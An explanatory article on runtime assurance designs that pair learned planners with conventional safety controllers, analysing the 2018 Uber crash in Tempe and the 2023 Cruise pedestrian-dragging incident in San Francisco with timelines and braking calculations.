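# Failures between learned planners and conventional safety controllers

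## How a learned planner is joined to a conventional safety controller

A learned planner is a component, trained on data or by trial and error, that proposes a machine's next action, such as steering left, descending or moving an arm to a shelf. A safety controller is software or hardware that limits, replaces or carries out those proposals, and engineers fix its behaviour in advance. Cars, drones, combat aircraft and factory robots now combine the two, and AI agents that act by calling software tools raise a similar design problem. Different teams often build and test the two parts by different methods, and accidents can arise from how the parts interact even if each works as its makers intended. Few publicly reported accidents involve a purely learned policy sending commands to a certified controller. Most of the evidence comes from machines that mix learned perception, hand-written planning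 and fixed safety logic, so it matters in each case which parts were learned.

### Why engineers pair them

Classical control methods have stability proofs but operate machines cautiously, while learned controllers perform better but lack formal verification (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*).

In commercial aviation, designers must show that safety constraints hold for every failure likelier than about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). A billion hours is some 114,000 years of continuous flying, so nobody can establish such a figure by flying a neural network and counting its mistakes. Proving that a large model is safe is also difficult. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation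 Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the models are too big for the proof methods and that there is often no exact property to prove. For example, "select a safe landing site" has a precise meaning only after somebody has specified the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the surroundings. Even a network that gives good answers may give them late, because the software that runs neural networks is designed for a good average speed and not a good worst case, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) points out.

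Runtime assurance lets engineers use a planner without verifying it. The system monitors the planner in operation and overrides it when a limit is near, so engineers need to verify only the part that does the overriding. Hobbs and colleagues note that this verification does not get harder as the planner grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the planner changes. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as a separation of capability from authority, meaning that the planner's power to move the machine stays conditional however capable it becomes.

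This approach adds a monitor and a controller that can break or that an attacker can reach. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller could do the job.

Aviation has a standard for this approach, F3269, which the standards body ASTM International first approved in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative or supplement to design-time assurance, the usual practice of gathering evidence before flight that each component is sound. The untrusted part, called a "complex function", can be a neural network, an off-the-shelf component without the required documentation, or a human pilot. The designer surrounds it with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch, all built to the level of rigour set by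 a safety assessment. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explained the reasoning behind the revision, include staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration, the German Aerospace Center and Boeing.

### Four arrangements

Control engineers devised the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to try out new controllers on running systems.

> planner or backup controller → switch → machine, with a monitor that sets the switch

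The planner controls the machine for as long as the backup could still recover it. Just before recovery would become impossible, the monitor switches control to the backup. The backup does not need to do the planner's job; it may only be able to brake, hover or land. Nesti and colleagues built a small version with a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. The planner was a neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, and the backup was a standard linear controller. They estimated the region of states from which the backup can restore balance and summarised the pendulum's state as one number, 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of that region. When a strong push left the network driving the pendulum towards a fall, the monitor switched to the backup, which recovered it. The weakness of the design is that the planner can operate only within the backup's proven recovery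 region, which may be small because the backup is weak or the proof is cautious.

A safety filter has no second driver.

> planner → filter → machine

The filter changes a proposed command as little as possible to meet a safety constraint. If the planner asks for an acceleration of 3 m/s² and the safe maximum is 2, the machine gets 2. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes the same layout for spacecraft, where commands pass through unchanged unless they would be unsafe. This gentler intervention uses computing power, because the filter typically solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Researchers disagree about whether it also gives a smoother ride. Hobbs and colleagues credit filters with removing chattering, the rapid switching back and forth between the planner's command and the safety controller's, but Jäger and colleagues list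 chattering among the drawbacks that filters introduce. Both may be right, because the smoothness holds in continuous-time mathematics, but software that recomputes the command at intervals can lose some of it.

In a parallel arrangement, the planner has its own line to the machine and a separate safety system can break in.

> planner → machine
> separate safety system → machine, with priority when it acts

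The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a conventional safety system that can override the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified planner in this case was a person rather than a learned system. Hobbs and colleagues class Auto GCAS as a Simplex design, and it follows the same logic. The practical difference is that the override is a separate product added to an aircraft that already has a controller, so its designers have to keep it from interfering. They ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". The system does not intervene during landings or aerial refuelling. A car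 with factory-fitted emergency braking and a self-driving system added later has the same layout, which matters for the fatal crash at Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

The last arrangement puts the conventional part underneath, as the one that obeys.

> planner → goal or waypoint → conventional controller → motors

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a surveillance drone built this way. A motion planner produces a series of waypoints, and a lower controller turns each into motor commands. When the team used the controllers of PX4, an open-source autopilot, to follow the waypoints, the drone overshot at high speed and took paths that ran into obstacles. PX4's controllers are conventional software, so a conventional controller is not necessarily safe. The team therefore split its safety requirement into two parts. The planned path must clear every obstacle, and the drone must stay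 close to that path.

Real machines often layer these arrangements. Hobbs and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft with a monitor and a backup at each of four levels, from assigning missions down to keeping the aircraft stable.

### When control changes hands

SOTER, a programming framework for robots, has an unusually explicit switching rule. A decision module chooses between an advanced controller, which is fast but unverified, and a safe controller, which is slower but verified. The module runs at a fixed period, Δ.

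1. Once every Δ, the decision module reads the state of the machine.
2. If the advanced controller is in charge, the module works out every state that the machine could reach within 2Δ under any commands at all, the worst included. If even one of those states is unsafe, the safe controller takes over.
3. If the safe controller is in charge, the module checks whether the machine has reached a smaller "safer" region inside the safe one. Only then does the advanced controller get the machine back.

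The check looks two periods (2Δ) ahead because detecting the danger and responding to it can each take up to one period. Suppose a check barely passes. By the next check, Δ later, the machine may be only Δ away from an unsafe state. The module then switches to the safe controller, which also runs on a schedule and may not act for up to another Δ. With a look-ahead of one period, the machine could already be unsafe by then.

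The condition for returning control to the advanced controller has to be stricter than plain safety. The safe controller is proven to keep the machine safe from anywhere in the safe region, right up to the boundary. The advanced controller has no such proof, and one bad command near the boundary could push the machine out before the next check. Desai and colleagues therefore require that, from anywhere in the safer region, the machine stays safe for 2Δ whatever the commands. This margin is needed for safety, and extra distance beyond it guards against chattering, in which the planner regains control where it lost it, repeats the same command, and loses control again at the next check. Chattering wears out actuators and can interrupt other components. In their drone experiments, Desai and colleagues drew the safer region at exactly the 2Δ line, the smallest margin their conditions permit,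 which guarantees the advanced controller only one period in charge. Nesti and colleagues left a much wider margin for their pendulum. The network loses control when the number reaches 1 and regains it only below 0.1, a threshold they chose by experiment.

Using the safe controller slows the drone down. One circuit took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, which could end in a collision, 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them. The advanced controller here was PX4, not a learned policy, although the team also showed a data-driven controller straying dangerously from a figure of eight. The proof treats the advanced controller as a black box, so it covers both learned and conventional controllers, provided that the designers know the full range of commands the controller can issue.

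### A cart and a wall

The arithmetic of a single safety margin shows how little it takes to break one. A cart rolls towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s², and a monitor checks the distance every 0.1 s. Stopping takes

v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m,

and between two checks the cart covers another 1 m. The monitor must therefore act with at least 11 m left. If it lets a check at 10.9 m go by, the next one will find 9.9 m, and no braking will then save the cart. (If the brake controller also has to wait up to 0.1 s for its turn, as SOTER assumes of its safe controller, the figure is 12 m.) Hobbs and colleagues separate, for this reason, the states that break no rule from the smaller set of states in which the machine can go on breaking none. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet.

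Now suppose the brakes take 0.3 s to engage, and nobody told the monitor's designers. The cart travels another 3 m at full speed during the delay, so the required distance is 14 m, but the monitor's threshold is still 11 m. The monitor triggers with 10 to 11 m left, the brakes engage with 7 to 8 m left, and the cart hits the wall at roughly 5 m/s. Both parts would pass their own tests, because the monitor followed its rule and the brakes delivered their specified deceleration.

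Desai and colleagues ran into this fault when they flew the protected drone in simulation for 104 hours and about 1,500 km. The safe controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, and the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer had not run the safe controller soon enough. The theorem still holds, but it assumes that the safe controller runs at least once every Δ, and the ordinary operating system did not always run it that often. The team expects a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes, which is plausible, though they had not yet tried it. Timing can be tight even on carefully chosen hardware. In 10,000 samples on the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues measured between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds for a full exchange with the neural network, against a control period of 4 milliseconds. Their monitor switches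 controllers if the network's answer is missing.

A threshold of 30 m would make the cart brake for walls it was never going to hit, although it would leave ample time for delays. Such false alarms, or interventions without danger, are a safety problem when a person can turn the system off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable it. The designers based their limit on a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. They set it at 1.5 seconds, so a recovery that starts with less time than that to spare does not count as a nuisance.

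### What both sides must agree on

The cart failed for want of one number. A designer who joins a planner to a safety controller has a longer list to settle.

- Both sides need the same units and coordinate frame. Zheng and colleagues add that the interface should carry how uncertain each item is and how long it stays valid, with a way to report "unknown".
- Timing has to cover the whole chain. ASTM requires designers to quantify delays from the sensor reading through to the end of the recovery, which would have caught the missing 0.3 s.
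- The two sides need a sound picture of the world, and it is risky for both to depend on the same one. If perception leaves out a pedestrian, Zheng and colleagues warn, later reasoning can be formally correct about a world that does not exist. A monitor that reads the same faulty picture will approve the plan. SOTER simply assumes that its estimate of the drone's state is accurate within bounds.
- Limits come in pairs: the boundary that the machine must never cross, and the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. A planner whose designers know only the outer boundary will keep running into the inner one.
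- Priority, or arbitration, is the rule that decides whose command the machine carries out when two controllers disagree. ASTM demands exactly one source of output at every moment and a ranking among recovery functions. The ranking can hurt. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and also to leave its permitted area; a system that deals with the ground first may fly it over the boundary.
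- After an override, each side needs to know what happened. Auto GCAS has to notify the pilot when a recovery starts and when it ends. Among the eight interfaces in ASTM's architecture, none carries such a notice back to the complex function. A learned planner without it may go on planning from a command that the machine never executed.

### What "certified" means

People use "certified" to mean several different things. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish certification from verification and validation. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements, validation whether it meets its users' needs, and certification whether it conforms to a set of criteria or standards for systems of its class. In SOTER, a "certified" controller is one with a proof that it keeps the robot within a safe region. ASTM calls its components "assured" rather than certified, meaning that there is enough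 evidence of an acceptable level of rigour.

Certification is valuable, but it covers a safety controller only under stated assumptions about the machine, the sensors and the clock. Hobbs and colleagues write that an assured mechanism keeps the whole system safe for all time, whatever the planner does, and also that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real machine departs far enough from it. Both statements are true, but the second matters more in practice. In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues (2023) put a formally verified backup behind a vehicle planner that was partly learned and partly based on physics. They describe the backup as excluding the possibility of collisions, but they report only a significant reduction in collisions in their hardest simulations.

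Engineers also knowingly give up parts of a guarantee. A strict version of the pendulum's monitor would predict the next state before passing on the network's command, because one bad command could in principle carry the pendulum past the point of recovery. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the problem never appeared in their tests. The choice was defensible, but it means that recovery is supported by testing and is no longer proven.

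Under ASTM's practice, runtime assurance bounds an aircraft's behaviour only where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can handle it. Operation anywhere else is out of scope, as is the integration of hardware with software. The practice also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly built complex function. Following the practice does not amount to certification, and when the committee wrote the 2021 edition, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions.

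## Tempe, 2018: two braking systems that could not work together

The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had both City Safety, Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and an experimental driving system added by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group that could also brake for her. The car's brake module had no rule for choosing between the two, so City Safety switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's system detected the pedestrian but recognised the danger very late and held back its own braking.

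The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m., the Volvo XC90 was travelling in the right-hand lane of a dry, streetlit road at about 45 mph, the speed limit. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. One operator sat behind the wheel to supervise.

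### From detection to impact

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Uber's system classes her as | Path it predicts, and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (lidar) | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the left lane and standing still, alternating |
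| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; emergency, braking on hold |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | hold ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | bicycle | operator takes the wheel |

(Some later accounts give slightly different times. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on the architecture of autonomous vehicles, has 6 seconds for the first detection and 1.3 for the decision to brake.)

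The sensors detected her in good time, about 350 feet (107 m) ahead and 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system logged no sensor fault. The software failed to predict where she would go. It predicted each object's path by combining a goal typical of the object's class with its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its history and treated it as new. Objects classed as "other" had no goal. The software assumed that they were standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

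Each time the label changed, the software therefore treated the woman as stationary again. Even when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the prediction was wrong, because the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would travel along it. For four seconds she walked across the road while the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

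Consistently classifying her as a pedestrian might have helped, because the software could project a pedestrian's path from her observed speed. But it did not consider that pedestrians might be trying to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators met jaywalkers on test drives and trained for them, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. This omission explains the bad predictions better than it explains why the system never recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB says little about that failure beyond the general difficulty of identifying objects.

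### Which parts were learned

The NTSB does not identify any component as learned. Its main report mentions machine learning once, in a general remark about how automated driving develops. Its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical document on which the timeline is based, does not mention machine learning.

Ranney, an engineer who worked on simulation at Uber, described the software more fully in *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, a talk published in June 2018. He called perception "mostly learned models" and said prediction combined hand-coded algorithms with learned models. Planning enforced the traffic laws, and the controls carried out the plan through the steering, brakes and accelerator. Slides for an earlier version of the talk, on the site of the software conference QCon (2018), are dated 12 days before the crash and show the same sequence from sensors to perception to prediction.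 Uber's statements about planning vary. Uber (2020) included a planning model in a diagram of its learned components, and another Uber page mentions deep learning for motion planning. None of these sources describes the software version in the crashed car.

The changing labels probably came from a learned classifier, and the rule that discarded the tracking history was probably hand-written. If so, the first failure arose between a learned component and a hand-written one within Uber's own software. Classifiers can switch labels on unusual objects, and a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night is fairly unusual. The next stage treated every change of label as a new object. A classifier that reported its uncertainty, as Zheng and colleagues recommend for such interfaces, would have given that stage better information. The emergency braking rules had fixed thresholds, and nothing in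 the investigation suggests that they were learned.

### One second without brakes

In Uber's system, an emergency was a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s². Tempe police found that the car could brake harder than 7 m/s² on that road, slowing at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s².

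The emergency procedure had three steps.

1. The system withheld its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. No alert told the operator that the second had begun.
2. If the hazard remained and braking within both limits would still prevent a collision, the system braked, up to those limits.
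3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the crash.

At Tempe the system took the third step. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Because of a communication delay, the logs do not show whether the slowdown had begun before the operator grabbed the wheel.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the hold because false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. That was a fair concern, since needless hard braking can cause a crash. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents before Tempe that involved Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The investigators do not report how many of those followed needless braking. They accepted that a brief hold may be reasonable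 in a system still under development, where errors are expected, but found that the hold reduced safety, particularly when combined with the decision not to brake when braking could only make a crash less severe.

The definitions also undermine the second step, although the NTSB does not make this point. An emergency began only when braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, and driving towards a real obstacle for another second increases the braking required. The system could therefore reach the second step only if the hazard had eased during that second, for instance because a pedestrian had stopped or the software had corrected a bad estimate. Otherwise, only the operator could brake hard, and they got no warning until that second was over.

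### What the hold and the limits cost

The estimate that follows is the author's own, not the NTSB's. At 1.2 seconds the car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and the logged speeds put it about 22 m from the point of impact. If it had braked at the full 7 m/s² from that instant, it would have hit her at

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s.

The jerk limit rules that out. If the braking builds up from zero at 5 m/s³, then after t seconds the car has lost 2.5t² of speed and covered 19.3t − (5/6)t³ metres. It reaches the 22 m mark after about 1.22 seconds, still moving at

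19.3 − 2.5 × 1.22² ≈ 15.6 m/s.

The actual impact speed was 39 mph, or 17.4 m/s. The comparison also includes a similar calculation for braking that starts only after the hold, with about 3.6 m left. Every figure in the table assumes that the system would brake to reduce the severity of a crash it could not avoid.

| Braking begins | Jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 7 m/s² at once |
|---|---|---|
| at 1.2 s, without the hold | 15.6 m/s | 8 m/s |
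| at 0.2 s, after the hold | close to the actual 17.4 m/s | 16.7 m/s |

Removing the hold alone would have reduced the impact speed by about 2 m/s, and removing the jerk limit alone would have reduced it by less than 1 m/s. Removing both would have cut the impact speed by more than half and the impact energy by about four-fifths. Either restriction alone was enough to make emergency braking nearly useless here, so an engineer who tested removing them one at a time could have concluded that neither mattered much.

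The figures are rough. The car was already slowing by about 1 m/s² for a planned right turn, and if the jerk-limited braking started from that deceleration, the impact speed would be about 14 m/s instead of 15.6. The estimate also leaves out any brake delay and treats the woman as standing still. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have given her roughly 0.4 seconds more to walk. The damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, the side she was heading for, so she might have got clear, but these numbers are not enough to tell.

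Even full braking would barely have stopped the car in time. At 0.92 g it needed about 20.7 m to stop, and a brake delay of less than a tenth of a second would have used up the remaining margin of just over a metre. Earlier recognition would have helped far more, because the car could have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding either of Uber's limits. It was still that far away 2.2 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted her path one second sooner, ordinary braking would have been enough and the emergency procedure would not have started.

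### Why Volvo's braking was off

City Safety warns the driver of a coming collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. The version in this car could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked normally when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. Volvo had given Uber access to the car's assistance systems to make this possible. In this case, Uber's system as a whole fills the role of the planner, and City Safety fills the role of the safety controller. NTSB does not report whether City Safety used trained components to recognize pedestrians.

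Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons why the systems could not run together. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. And if both systems sent braking commands, the brake module had not been designed to give either one priority. ASTM's standard requires such an arbitration rule for aircraft, but the car had none for these two systems. If the module had obeyed whichever command braked harder, City Safety could have braked during Uber's one-second hold, and its false alarms would have braked the car directly. Setting the priority was a design decision, and until somebody made it, switching one system off was the simplest way to avoid a conflict.

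Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph.

City Safety began to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Detecting the pedestrian slightly sooner helped a little, but City Safety's ability to brake hard immediately made a bigger difference.

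The simulation is probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The result also does not perfectly match the published specifications. According to NTSB, City Safety could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian at speeds up to 43 mph and could slow the car by at most 28 mph. The test car was traveling at nearly 44 mph at 1.4 seconds, so the maximum reduction would leave it at about 16 mph, not under 10. Physical tests support the general finding. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, repeated the scene on a closed course with the same model at the right speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

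The investigators concluded that Volvo's systems "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports this as a finding that they would likely have prevented it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, says that emergency braking was disabled, which merges two separate decisions. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and Uber's own system could brake, but its rules stopped it from braking hard enough or soon enough.

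### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Streaming service records show that a television programme was playing the whole time. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, which the NTSB found would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

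She disputes parts of this account. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradict this. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, she also claims that Uber told her to monitor its Slack channel continuously, while Uber says she was to do so only when not driving. She also believed that an automatic braking system was running. If so, her mistake is understandable, because the same car did have automatic braking whenever she drove it herself.

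The operator was inattentive, but the design was also weak because it relied on her constant attention. Research cited by NTSB consistently finds that people are poor at watching for rare failures in automation and get worse as the automation improves. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Volvo's warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, about a second and a half before she looked up. The investigators' braking figures indicate that a driver had to be braking hard by roughly 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. The warning would have left her about half a second to react, which is very little for someone watching television, although later braking could still have made the crash less severe.

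Uber had also weakened its supervision of operators. Until the autumn of 2017, its cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which also let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The company had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for AI-based systems, adds organisational causes from an earlier analysis, including pressure to deliver a working system and a tendency to put normal performance ahead of safety.

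Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and only the operator was indicted.

### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with City Safety's collision warning and emergency braking switched on. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system gets priority when both command emergency braking. The priority depends on the circumstances, but the NTSB does not give the details. Both obstacles to running the systems together were therefore solvable, at least while public-road testing was suspended.

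Uber shortened the one-second hold in stages and then removed it. The new software brakes hard even when it can only make a crash less severe, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. In the author's estimate above, removing the hold and raising the limit lowers the impact speed to about 10.6 m/s if the 7 m/s² ceiling stays in place. The software also keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and it includes crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible intentions. Two people again ride in each car, and a camera system chimes if the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

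Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied closely. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the hold. Its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so that record shows little about how often they would brake needlessly at the 45 mph they had been allowed in Tempe.

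## San Francisco, 2023: a fallback manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped with her trapped underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began a pull-over manoeuvre, a fallback meant to clear the traffic lane after a collision, and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). She survived, but the manoeuvre almost certainly made her injuries worse. Uber's emergency procedure at Tempe had held back the brakes, whereas Cruise's car braked to a halt before its fallback moved it again.

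Most of the evidence comes from two firms that Cruise hired. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, looked for the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports together but blacked out much of the technical detail. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) pieces together the timings from both reports and reaches harsher conclusions than they do. Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

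### Two collisions in three seconds

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, the Cruise car nearer the kerb. When the light turned green, both drove across the intersection towards a crosswalk on the far side. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

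| Seconds from contact with the Cruise car | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | she enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | she leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | about 15 | she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | the Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | about 17.6 | Cruise's software loses its steady track of her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | she lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m ahead |
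| −0.25 | 19.1 | the software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | the front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | slowing | the left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | the car stops |
| 1.83 | 0, then up to 7.7 | the car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | not published | a mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | the car comes to rest |

Exponent identifies one learned component, a deep-learning model that predicted where objects around the car would go. Cruise blacked out most of the description of perception and planning, so outsiders cannot tell how much of either was learned.

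The model correctly predicted that the woman would be out of the car's lane by the time the car arrived. Based on that prediction, the car accelerated for the whole 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, which left less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman points out that under California's road rules, drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk should slow down.

By 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car struck the woman, the learned model's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. The planning software had no rule for using this information. It compared each path only with the Cruise car's own, and did not account for how a collision between the woman and the Nissan might affect the Cruise car.

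After the Nissan hit her, the self-driving car's software recognised her only intermittently, for the last time 0.3 seconds before the car struck her. The car eventually braked for something in the road ahead, which it was not tracking as a pedestrian, but slowed by only half a mile per hour before hitting her.

Could it have avoided her? Exponent calculated that the car had to command braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, which is also the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that an immediate response would have prevented the collision. That is true, but it leaves no time at all for recognising her. The case for braking earlier is stronger. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was still about 23 m short of the point of contact, going by the published speeds. Suppose it had taken a full second to respond and then braked at a moderate 2.5 m/s². It would have had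 about 15 m left and needed

7.9² / (2 × 2.5) ≈ 12.5 m.

Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with its own deadline, which fell about 2.1 seconds after that first impact, although the blacked-out pages may contain an explanation. Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. It allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

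### Why the car moved again

Cruise's Collision Detection Subsystem software was responsible for detecting collisions and choosing the car's response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would often pull over out of traffic and otherwise stay where it was. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. Exponent describes thresholds, ranked severity levels and a prescribed manoeuvre. These look like fixed rules, although neither document excludes a trained component.

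At San Francisco, two of the inputs to these rules were wrong.

| Question | Answer the software used | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the car hit something? | yes | yes |
| Could it be a person? | yes | yes |
| Where was the impact? | side | front |
| Is the car already in an acceptable stopping place? | no | yes |

A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software used the milder response, an "outermost lane stop". It did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop, so the car drove on to find one.

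The software inferred the point of impact from where its tracking had placed the object just before the collision. By then the woman was so close that the lidar sensors could detect little of her except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the tracking placed her beside the car. The collision logic relied on the same perception system that had already lost track of her, and it had no independent measurement of where the bumper had made contact.

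The other error was in the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, so with a correct map it would apparently have had no reason to move. Exponent treats the side-impact label as the root cause and the map as a contributing factor, but correcting either error should have kept the car still. Koopman argues that maps will inevitably contain errors and that such a system has to tolerate them. Cruise's recall report does not mention the map. The remedy was an update to the collision subsystem, which Cruise stated would have kept the car stationary in the same crash.

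When responding to a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. Exponent concludes that the earlier trouble in classifying the woman made no difference at this stage. Cruise's rules therefore allowed the car to drive off after a side impact with a possible person, and the car did so that night because the software had wrongly labelled theَcollision as a side impact. The rule is doubtful even when the label is correct, because somebody struck by the side of a car can fall in front of a rear wheel.

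The recall, numbered 23E-086, covered 950 copies of the driverless software. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered just over five million miles before this collision. The chance of such a collision within that distance would have been about 5 percent at a rate of one per 100 million miles and about 40 percent at one per 10 million. A single crash is weak evidence, but it favours the more frequent end of Cruise's range.

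### Why wheel slip ended the dragging

The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of the left wide-angle camera the whole time. The software detected her legs briefly while she was under the car, but never classified or tracked them.

The problem did show up in simpler signals. The traction control system, which limits wheelspin, reacted 3.8 seconds after contact because her body was resisting the car's movement. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel's rotation had diverged enough from that of the other three to put the car into a "degraded state", which triggered the final stop. Cruise uses this term for a car with a failure that limits its ability to drive.

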